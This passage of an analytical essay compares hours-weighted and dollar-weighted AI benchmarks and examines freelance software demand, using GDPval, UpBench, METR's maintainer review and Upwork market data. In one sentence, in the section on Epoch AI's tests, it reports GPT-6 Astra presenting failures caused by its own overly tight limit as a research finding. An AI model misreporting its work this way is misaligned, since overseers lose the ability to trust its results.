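One model can only move the data, and another can do only the two shorter tasks. At a single wage, their dollar shares are 60% and 40%, the same as their shares of the hours. With three wages, the first model's share falls to 25% and the second's rises to 75%. The work the second model completes pays an average of $112.50 an hour, compared with $60 for all the work, so its dollar share is 40% × 112.5/60 = 75%.

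GDPval uses one wage per occupation, so the prices of its software developer tasks, of which the public set has only five, add no information beyond the estimated hours. Five hours of a developer's work on a security emergency have the same price as five hours on a cosmetic change. Wages do differ across occupations, so a dollar share across occupations also reflects whether a model is better at the work of well-paid professions. But those wages come from a national table and don't depend on the individual task.

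An hours-weighted success rate differs from a time horizon because it depends on how many long tasks the benchmark includes. The two can therefore move differently as models improve, even though both are calculated from the same task times and results. On GDPval they should at least move in the same direction, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

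### A benchmark with separate times and prices

We need tasks whose prices and times come from different sources to find out whether prices add anything in practice. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu, provides both for 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks are office work that a junior employee or intern might do, not programming.

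At least two people did each task without AI, and a third did it if their times differed by more than 30%. They could earn bonuses for speed but had to redo work that an expert rejected. Each task's time is the average of its two shortest acceptable attempts. The average across the benchmark is 2.32 hours.

For about a fifth of the tasks, the price came from people who had previously paid for similar work online. Three experts estimated the rest, and the researchers dropped any estimate that was far from the other two. Prices average $6.86, or about $3 an hour. Nobody paid these prices for the tasks as tested, but unlike GDPval's prices, they aren't calculated from the recorded times.

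The benchmark gives partial credit, and Zhou and colleagues report totals weighted by hours and by price. Dividing those by the total hours and the total price gives shares that can be compared directly:

| | Tasks weighted equally | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempt | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
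| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 has the best average score, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads once tasks are weighted by value, a difference Zhou and colleagues emphasize. Qwen3.7-Plus also leads when tasks are weighted by hours, so its lead doesn't depend on prices. Switching from hours to prices moves MiniMax M3 from third to last and leaves the other models in the same order. The work MiniMax M3 completed was worth about $2.50 an hour, compared with $3.07 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

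With 100 tasks and gaps this small, even MiniMax's drop could be chance. The test also leaves out the leading American models. Within these limits, it suggests that weighting by value changes the results mostly because it gives long tasks more weight, and that prices change them a little further.

Zhou and colleagues don't report the correlation between price and time, but they released both figures for every task, so anyone can calculate it. The experts who estimated prices considered how complex each task was and what people who do such work usually earn. If they guessed the hours and applied a usual wage, a high correlation would partly reflect their method. The 0.785 correlation on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence, since most of its prices are what clients paid, but the freelancers reported both price and time from memory. A correlation on GDPval would mean little, because its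 formula calculates price from time.

### Similar prices for very different hours

Pay varies much more across kinds of work than within one. Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The average Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $600, while APEX-Agents tasks take about two hours each. They point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600. The freelance project takes more than 14 times as long, but the two could cost about the same.

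Whether they are equal depends on which price we use. The freelancers averaged about $21 an hour, and a lawyer would have to cost over $300 an hour for two hours to exceed $600. *$OneMillion-Bench* uses $243 an hour for lawyers outside China, which makes two hours worth $486. But that rate is what an employer pays for a lawyer, while the freelance price is what a client paid, and law firms charge clients more than their lawyers cost. A wage-based price could therefore understate the value of legal work compared with freelance work, even if the hour estimates were perfect.

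The comparison between animators and lawyers shows that AI's progress across professions can look very different when measured in dollars rather than hours. It is weaker evidence about software, because two programmers usually differ far less in training, location and legal qualifications than an animator and a lawyer do. To make the same argument for software, researchers would need programming jobs with similar hours but very different pay, with both figures recorded independently.

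### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham also argue that high scores on benchmarks like these would not show that AI could take over whole professions. In all three they reviewed, the AI gets one written request and hands in a result, without being able to ask what the client meant or get comments on a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide exactly the files the task requires, and no task involves a company's wider policies or plans. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI mastered such tasks, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers with coding agents already do.

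Some direct evidence indicates that the missing context matters. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, and GPT-5 did worse. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a self-contained task can leave out. In one GDPval task, a reporter edits a story using sources that someone has already collected, but reporters most want to hand over to AI the work of checking facts across sources. GDPval's hours for this task therefore exclude collecting the sources and much of the checking.

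The best reply is that freelance work is often self-contained. A client who hires a stranger to animate a product or fix a bug has already separated the job from the rest of the business and written down what is needed. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that projects with little context are more realistic for freelancing than for office work. If the client gets an acceptable result from AI, the freelancer loses the entire payment, whether or not AI could run the client's company. Employers could also divide more of their work this way as AI gets cheaper, much as Expensify wrote up bugs for outsiders to fix.

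I find this reply convincing for small, fixed-price jobs, though freelancers also talk to their clients. In the bounty jobs that Tan and colleagues studied, people usually refined the plan through discussion. A benchmark that supplies the final brief removes that work but still values the job at its full price.

The reply is much weaker for prices based on wages. A salary also pays for attending meetings, knowing how the company's systems fit together and being available when something breaks. GDPval prices a five-hour task at one eighth of a 40-hour week's pay. If AI does that task, the employer saves that money only if it pays for five fewer hours of work, and an employee on a fixed salary costs the same as before.

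## Upwork's tests of AI agents, and whether clients would accept the work

Most dollar-scored benchmarks credit an AI agent with a job's full price as soon as its work passes a check, but a freelancer gets paid when a client accepts the work, often after the client has asked for changes. Upwork, where SWE-Lancer's jobs came from, ran a test that includes part of this process by giving agents a second try after an expert has commented on the first.

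### How Upwork chose and graded the jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 322 jobs that clients posted on Upwork and paid freelancers to complete. All of the researchers work for Upwork, which publishes the results as the Human+Agent Productivity Index. Some accounts, such as one by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), call it the Human+AI Productivity Index.

The researchers kept only fixed-price jobs that clients paid for in a single installment. Freelancers then checked that each post and its attachments contained everything needed to do the work without substantial follow-up questions. According to Upwork, 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, below Expensify's standard $250 for a bug fix. The company deliberately left out complex and open-ended jobs, which it describes as typical of most work on its site. Upwork said in its press release that simple jobs like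 the ones it tested account for less than 6% of client spending on the site.

Experienced freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 pass/fail criteria for each job, and freelancers from the same group applied them to the AI's work. An agent was counted as completing a job if its work met every criterion marked critical or important. (According to Upwork's website, the work had to meet all the criteria, which would be stricter.) Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders would agree.

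Some of the criteria are odd. In one sample job, a client wanted a 500-word medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later. The criteria include a specific title about the causes of obesity and several mentions of a Dr. Lalezari, so they seem to describe one finished article, and a good post about diabetes would fail. However, the researchers' outline of the procedure includes the criteria in the agent's inputs, which would give the agent a clearer brief than the original freelancer had.

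### What "up to 70%" is a percentage of

Yi and colleagues tested three models from 2025 in the same simple scaffold. When an agent failed a job, a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained the problems. The agent then revised its work, and the freelancer graded it again. The job counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Extra jobs | Extra jobs as a share of those completed alone |
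|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 37 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 40 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 45 | 71% |

Upwork's headline result was that working with people raised agents' completion rates by "up to 70%". That figure comes from GPT-5, which completed 63 of the 322 jobs alone and 45 more with human help. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, and GPT-5 still failed two thirds of the jobs. Its relative gain is large mainly because it completed so few jobs alone. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only eight fewer jobs than GPT-5, but its relative gain was 29% because it had completed more alone.

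It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. The researchers did not give agents a second try without it, and extra attempts can raise scores even without feedback. On SWE-Lancer, o1 nearly tripled its coding score when it had seven unaided attempts. The freelancers also told each agent which criteria it had missed and then graded it on the same ones.

Feedback has to be cheap to be worthwhile on jobs this small. Yi and colleagues model the expected net value of a method as

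E(V) = s·V − c

where s is its chance of success, V is the value of the finished job and c is the cost of the method. Feedback pays if V is greater than the extra cost divided by the gain in s. For GPT-5 that gain was 0.14, so feedback costing an average of $10 per job pays only on jobs worth more than about $70. At $30, the threshold is about $215, more than the budget of at least nine in ten jobs in the set.

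The model also allows for hiring a person to do the whole job, but the benchmark can't show how often that fails because it includes only jobs that freelancers completed successfully.

### The software jobs

Agents did best on web, mobile and software development, but the percentages imply that this category had only 19 jobs.

| Model | Software jobs completed alone | After one round of feedback |
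|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 (68%) | 16 (84%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 (58%) | 14 (74%) |
| GPT-5 | 10 (53%) | 12 (63%) |

The largest relative gain here is 27%, for Gemini, far below the headline figure. Feedback was still fairly effective, turning at least eight of the three models' 23 first-try failures into successes, compared with about one in six failures across all categories. With so few jobs, this difference could easily be chance. Each job changes a model's success rate by more than 5 percentage points, and a first-try result of 13 out of 19 is compatible with a true success rate from about 45% to 85%.

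These jobs are also small and carefully selected, so a 68% success rate on them is weak evidence of how agents would do on the larger software contracts that Upwork left out.

### Upwork's interest in the answer

Upwork makes money when clients hire people through its site. Its head of AI, Andrew Rabinovich, told the technology news site VentureBeat that agents "aren't that good" on their own and that the results supported the company's belief in people and AI working together. Upwork now also sells finished work produced by people and AI together, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. Upwork reported that agents fail alone and improve with expert help, which is the finding that would best suit its business.

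Some design choices worked against this interest. Upwork picked jobs that agents had a reasonable chance of completing, and its researchers published a long list of limitations. Other choices made agents look weaker. The agents had no web access, and two of Upwork's five sample jobs, collecting sales leads online and copying a website's listings of bank branches, can't be done without it, however capable the model is. The models are also old, and newer ones do far better on the Remote Labor Index.

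### What a client pays for besides the deliverable

An agent might not have been paid for a job even if its work passed every criterion. Upwork acknowledges that its index doesn't measure tone or style, so a "complete" project may fall short of what a professional delivered. Yi and colleagues also say their criteria omit things that influence a real client, including communication and revisions.

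A freelancer first has to win the job. The client who wanted the bank listings asked applicants to type "Banks" at the top of their proposals to prove they had read the post. The medical blog post was a trial for a full-time writing position, so the client was also paying to find out whom to hire. An agent taking the benchmark doesn't have to compete with other applicants, and no later job depends on its work.

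The freelancer may also need to ask what the client means. Upwork removed most of this work from its tests by keeping only job posts that were complete as written. After delivery, the client may ask for changes or find faults. Expensify held back payment for a week for this reason, and paid less if the fix had broken something. If an AI agent's code breaks a client's website a month later, whoever deployed the agent has to deal with it.

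### Crediting a $400 job

Suppose a job pays $400 and takes a freelancer eight hours, or $50 an hour. The freelancer spends six hours on the deliverable and two on questions, revisions and other dealings with the client. An AI agent produces the deliverable instead, but its first version fails. An expert paid $50 an hour spends one hour reviewing it, and the agent's second version passes.

| What the calculation includes | Credit to the agent |
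|---|---|
| The full payout | $400 |
| After paying for the hour of expert review | $350 |
| After paying for the two hours of client work, which a person still does | $250 |
| After paying for a review of one similar job that the agent failed | $200 |

For this job alone, the most defensible figure is $250 minus the cost of running the model. The $250 is the value of the five hours of human work that the client no longer needs to buy. The last row matters for a client who sends the agent many jobs. If the agent fails half of them even after a review, the savings from each success also have to cover the cost of reviewing one failure.

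The agent could not have earned the $250 alone, because without the expert the job would have failed and paid nothing. A benchmark of unaided work should therefore record $0, and METR would count the attempt as a failure when calculating a time horizon. But if the aim is to estimate how much paid labor AI replaces, $0 is too low, because it leaves out five hours of work, and $400 is too high.

In this example, measuring in dollars shows something that hours don't if the reviewer earns more than the freelancer. At $100 an hour for the review, the agent still saves five hours of human work, but its credit falls from $250 to $200. Reviewing can also be expensive. On GDPval, an expert's check cost about 24% as much as doing the task, which would be about $95 on a $400 task.

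### Code that passes its tests but not its review

Maintainers of open-source software decide whether to merge a contributor's code into the project. Expensify paid its freelancers only after their code was merged. METR (2026) examined how much AI-written code maintainers would merge after it passed automated tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written attempts to fix real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

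The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. To make this adjustment, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some of the rejected code was just badly written, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the problem.

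This standard would cut earnings on a dollar-scored benchmark roughly in half if maintainers were equally strict about cheap and expensive jobs. SWE-Lancer's tests operate the whole app, so they may catch more broken features than SWE-bench's tests do, but they can't detect code that is hard to maintain.

A time horizon would also fall, and by a larger factor. If a model's success rate at a given task length drops from 60% to 30%, the log-odds of success fall by 1.25. At METR's usual slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, that shortens the horizon by 2.1 doublings, to less than a quarter of its former length, while the success rate only halves.

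METR's estimates of time horizons on these tasks fell even further when based on the maintainers' decisions instead of the automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8, and GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. These numbers are rough, because SWE-bench gives human times only in broad ranges and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR doesn't mention adjusting the horizons for the 68% baseline. If it didn't adjust them, some of the drop comes from strictness that human programmers would face as well.

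If every model's horizon shrank by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the data were too noisy to estimate a separate doubling time with any confidence.

The study probably understates how much of the agents' work could be merged in practice, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Upwork's software results suggest that a round of comments would make some of the rejected work acceptable, though this would take a reviewer's time.

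### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI applied an employer's standard instead of a maintainer's. It gave AI models tasks from its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the work would have been acceptable from an employee without revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

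A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results.

Part of the reason no model succeeded is how Epoch AI maintains the test. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look less useful than they are. Most of the tasks also aren't software jobs, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

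Epoch AI's tasks have no payouts, but if they did, any dollar score that required full completion would be zero by Epoch's standard. With partial credit and the same price for every task, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would each score 65%. The choice between full and partial credit also affects time horizons, because METR uses a threshold to turn graded results into successes and failures. A model with no perfect scores at any task length would have no measurable horizon if only perfect scores counted, but the same work could produce a long horizon if the threshold were 60%.

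The right threshold for acceptable work depends on who is buying it. A client who would otherwise hire a freelancer might accept work that falls short of what Epoch AI expects from its employees. If so, a benchmark of freelance work should count the job as completed.

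## Prices and demand for freelance software work

The prices in a dollar-scored benchmark come from clients who now have AI tools. A client who would once have paid $250 for a small fix can try ChatGPT first. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, this is likely to affect freelancers before employees, because companies owe freelancers no severance and can stop posting jobs.

### Larger jobs at nearly the same hourly rate

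On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents it as evidence of larger budgets and more work on AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. AI-related job posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those of other posts, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. For hourly jobs, the midpoint of the offered rate was only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired on AI-related hourly contracts recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

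The AI-related jobs probably cost more mainly because they were bigger. If fixed-price jobs differed in the same way as hourly ones, 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would raise the price by 43%, close to the 52% in the study. On a logarithmic scale, the extra hours would account for 82% of the price gap and the higher rate for 4%, leaving 14% unexplained. This is only a rough check, because the three figures come from different sets of contracts and nobody recorded the hours on the fixed-price jobs.

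Companies with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI, so the study doesn't show that AI made the jobs bigger. The price data end in April 2026, leave out the top 1% of posted prices, and record what clients offered rather than what freelancers received. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the impression that AI creates larger freelance jobs, though the 1.5% figure does little to help their marketing.

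This estimate is lower than the one in Upwork's earlier *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, which put the hourly rate for AI-related work over 40% higher than for other work. The two figures cover different periods and may define rates differently, but the later figure's adjustment for type of work probably explains much of the gap. If AI-related jobs are mostly in well-paid fields such as machine learning, their average rate will be high even if clients pay no extra for AI within each field.

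### Fewer contracts where AI can do more of the work

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Each freelancer had started at least one contract in 2022, so all were active around ChatGPT's release that November. Siddiq and Zhang asked whether freelancers lost more work after the release if AI could do more of what they sold.

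Each freelancer's exposure to AI is the share of tasks in a matching occupation that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less, at the same quality. Translation has the highest score, 0.80, and audio production scores zero. Siddiq and Zhang divided the scores by 0.80, so that they run from 0 to 1, and fitted the equation

log(1 + contracts) = a + ρE + λP + θ(E × P)

where contracts is the number a freelancer won in a quarter, E is exposure, and P is 0 before ChatGPT and 1 afterward. The coefficient θ measures how much further demand fell in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. It came out at −0.0725, a relative fall of about 7%. Over the last four quarters the fall was 9.6%.

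The 7% applies to translators, and the implied effect for programmers is much smaller. Front-end development, the kind of work in SWE-Lancer, has an exposure score of 0.308, which implies a fall of about 2.8%. Full-stack and back-end development score 0.053, which implies a fall of about 0.5%. But these scores are a poor guide to programming today. A score of 0.053 would mean that AI could greatly speed up only about one in twenty of a software developer's tasks. The scores come from a 2024 paper and cover a language model used by itself, without the tools that let a coding agent run its code and fix the errors.

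The study also counts contracts rather than dollars, so a freelancer who replaces five $250 jobs with one $5,000 job counts as a drop in demand despite earning four times as much. The sample includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so it omits anyone who had closed their account by then. If more people quit in exposed fields, the true fall was larger than the study found.

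To learn what helped freelancers get hired, Siddiq and Zhang then predicted each freelancer's contracts in each quarter from self-description, credentials, reputation and posted hourly rate. They fitted the model with every combination of these four factors and averaged how much each one changed the result. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

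Demand in exposed fields moved toward cheaper freelancers, which is evidence against the idea that clients gave price more weight because they took a high rate as a sign of quality. Over the last four quarters, the gap in demand between the more and less expensive halves narrowed by an extra 7.9%. This result is less certain than the fall in demand, because when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among types of work, about 12% of the shuffles produced a shift at least as large.

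### Contracts of $500 and below

On Upwork's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, chief executive Hayden Brown said that faster AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less (MarketBeat, *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In Intrinsic Alpha's version of the call (2026), Brown added that the trend was not new but that "the pace of AI automation was faster than previously seen."

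Many benchmark jobs fall in this price range, including Expensify's standard bug fixes, at least half of the Remote Labor Index projects and most of the jobs in Upwork's agent tests. These benchmarks therefore draw heavily on the part of the market where clients have been cutting back.

Brown also blamed geopolitical instability and fears about war for a slowdown in larger contracts that quarter. Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* quotes Brown calling AI "marginally a net headwind" for the company overall, though Upwork expects AI to become a benefit in the longer term.

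Figures for software are harder to find. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports counts by Vollna, a data company that analyzed more than 2.2 million Upwork job posts from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 major categories, and by 27% in IT and networking. Translation posts fell less, by 20%, even though Siddiq and Zhang rate translation as far more exposed than any kind of programming. Upwork lists app and website development in a separate category, so the 27% fall is mostly in work such as running databases, servers and networks. The figure is also based on raw counts, and some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI.

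Entry-level posts fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole site. Because entry-level posts made up less than 9% of the total in 2025, the other posts must have fallen by about 18%. These figures therefore don't show that AI mainly hurts beginners.

Spending fell much less than the number of posts. In the second quarter of 2026, clients spent $966.4 million through Upwork, 3.6% less than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The number of active clients fell 4%, but spending per client reached a record $5,230, and the average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours. Spending fell to $914 million in the third quarter, which Upwork (2026) said was above its forecast. The company also reported a continuing shift toward "higher-value, more complex work".

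If 19% fewer posts bring in 3.6% less money, spending per post rises by about 19%. This can happen without any client paying more for a particular job, because the average rises when cheap jobs disappear. The same effect could explain part of an earlier finding, reported by The Decoder, that client budgets rose by 5.71% after ChatGPT's release. That study also found fewer posts for work that AI could automate.

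Some companies have cut their freelance spending far more. beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts* summarizes a study of businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. Online freelance marketplaces' share of these businesses' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI model providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI share grew more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the AI spending must have come from elsewhere. The decline is also measured from a year before ChatGPT's release, and it covers all kinds of freelance work.

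### Demand for experienced programmers

More experienced programmers seem to have done better. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* describes research that found demand for coding fell for novices as clients looked for people with more experience, whereas demand for writing and translation fell most for experienced freelancers. Demand for chatbot and language-processing work nearly tripled after ChatGPT's release, and total demand for freelancers rose.

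One explanation is that AI can produce translations that clients will use unedited, while generated code still needs someone who can tell whether it works and fit it into a larger system. More recent job posts are consistent with this, as Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related posts in IT and networking ask for expert-level experience.

There is less evidence that experienced programmers are being paid more. Clients can insist on experience without raising their rates, especially if many experienced people are looking for work. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. More freelancers and fewer active clients would normally push prices down, regardless of how capable AI models were.

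Growing demand hasn't guaranteed better pay for AI work either. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%, so total income from these contracts rose by about 65%. The OpenAI and Upwork study found 52% higher budgets for AI-related posts, which is compatible with this fall because the study compared them with other posts, not with earlier AI-related posts.

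### A benchmark with new prices every year

SWE-Lancer's payouts date from before its release in February 2025. Updating them every year as the market changes, or replacing the jobs with newly posted ones, could make a better model look worse.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 software jobs, and by 2026 AI has cut the price of the two kinds of work it can do by 80%, while the price of large projects hasn't changed.

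| Jobs | Price in 2024 | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 small fixes | $250 each | $50 each |
| 30 new features | $1,000 each | $200 each |
| 10 large projects | $5,000 each | $5,000 each |
| **Total** | **$95,000** | **$59,000** |

The best model of 2024 can do only the small fixes. The best model of 2026 can do the features as well.

| | Success rate | Earned at 2024 prices | Earned at 2026 prices |
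|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 60% | $15,000 (15.8%) | $3,000 (5.1%) |
| 2026 model | 90% | $45,000 (47.4%) | $9,000 (15.3%) |

If researchers score each model at the prices of its own year, earnings fall from $15,000 for the older model to $9,000 for the newer one, and the dollar share falls from 15.8% to 15.3%. Yet the newer model can do everything the older one could, plus 30 larger jobs. When both models are scored at the same year's prices, whichever year is used, the newer model earns three times as much as the older one. The apparent decline comes entirely from changing the prices between the two tests.

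Building the benchmark from new job posts makes this worse. Suppose that by 2026 clients use AI to do all the small fixes themselves and no longer post them. The benchmark then has 40 jobs worth $56,000 in total, and the newer model earns $6,000, or 10.7%. Losing the easy jobs lowers even the model's success rate, which doesn't depend on money, to 75% from the 90% it would have scored on the original jobs.

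The 80% price cut is deliberately large. Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers' hourly rates were fairly stable, varying much more between people than over time for the same person. But the price of a job can fall sharply even if the hourly rate stays the same. If a freelancer charges $50 an hour and AI cuts a fix from five hours to one, the price drops from $250 to $50.

At 2024 prices, the newer model can do 47.4% of the work that clients used to pay people for. At 2026 prices, it can do 15.3% of the work by value, and this share matters more to a freelancer deciding what to learn next. Clients have saved $36,000 on the same 100 jobs, which neither share measures. Autoflation comes closer to measuring such savings because it uses fixed projects and professionals' prices.

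Fixed prices become harder to use as the benchmark grows. If researchers added a job first posted in 2026, they would have to estimate its 2024 price because they couldn't observe it.

### Timing people who work with AI

Human completion times can shift for the same reason. Suppose that a feature takes people 20 hours to build without AI and four hours with it. A model that succeeds on half of such features has a horizon of about 20 hours if researchers timed people without AI, and about four hours if they timed people with it. If AI makes people k times faster at every task, all the task lengths shrink by a factor of k, and so does every model's horizon.

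AI probably won't speed up every task equally. If it speeds up features but large projects still take 100 hours, the gap between a feature and a large project grows from 2.3 doublings of task length to 4.6. The same drop in a model's success is then spread over twice as many doublings, so the new times would make its fitted curve about half as steep between those lengths, as well as changing its time horizon.

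Researchers can keep the times for new tasks comparable with those for old ones by asking people to work without AI, as Zhou and colleagues did when they timed office tasks. They have no equivalent method for prices, because they can't observe what clients would pay if AI didn't exist.

Timing new tasks with people who work without AI may become less reliable as programmers lose practice at working unaided. If a fix that took five hours in 2024 takes an out-of-practice programmer eight hours in 2028, new tasks will look longer than equally difficult old ones, and horizons measured on them will be too long. Timing some of the old tasks again with new people would show whether programmers have slowed down. Finding skilled programmers willing to work without AI could become a harder problem.

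### More code than finished software

Both measures credit an AI system for finishing tasks, which doesn't necessarily produce software that people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

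At the top of that range, programmers produced 2.8 times as much coding activity but 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much activity. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, which a count of releases wouldn't measure. Some may have gone into experiments or been waiting for review. A review backlog is plausible, given how much working code the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected.

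Take a company that needs 100 hours of work for each release, of which 40 go to writing code and 60 to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. AI takes over all of the coding and none of the rest. A benchmark made from the company's coding tasks would give the AI a success rate and a dollar share of 100%, but the effect on jobs depends on how many releases the company then makes:

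| Change in releases | Human hours needed, compared with before |
|---|---|
| No change | 40% fewer |
| 30% more | 22% fewer |
| 67% more | About the same |

A company that more than doubled its releases would need to hire. The AI's time horizon and dollar share would be the same in every row.

Freelancers who sell only the coding are more exposed than the company's employees. If the company used to buy those 40 hours from outside, the freelancers lose all of that work even in the last row, while the employees get 67% more to do. A high dollar share on freelance coding jobs therefore works better as a warning to the people who do those jobs than as a forecast of total software employment. To forecast the total, we would also need to know how much of the work lies outside the benchmark's tasks and how much more software people will want when it gets cheaper.
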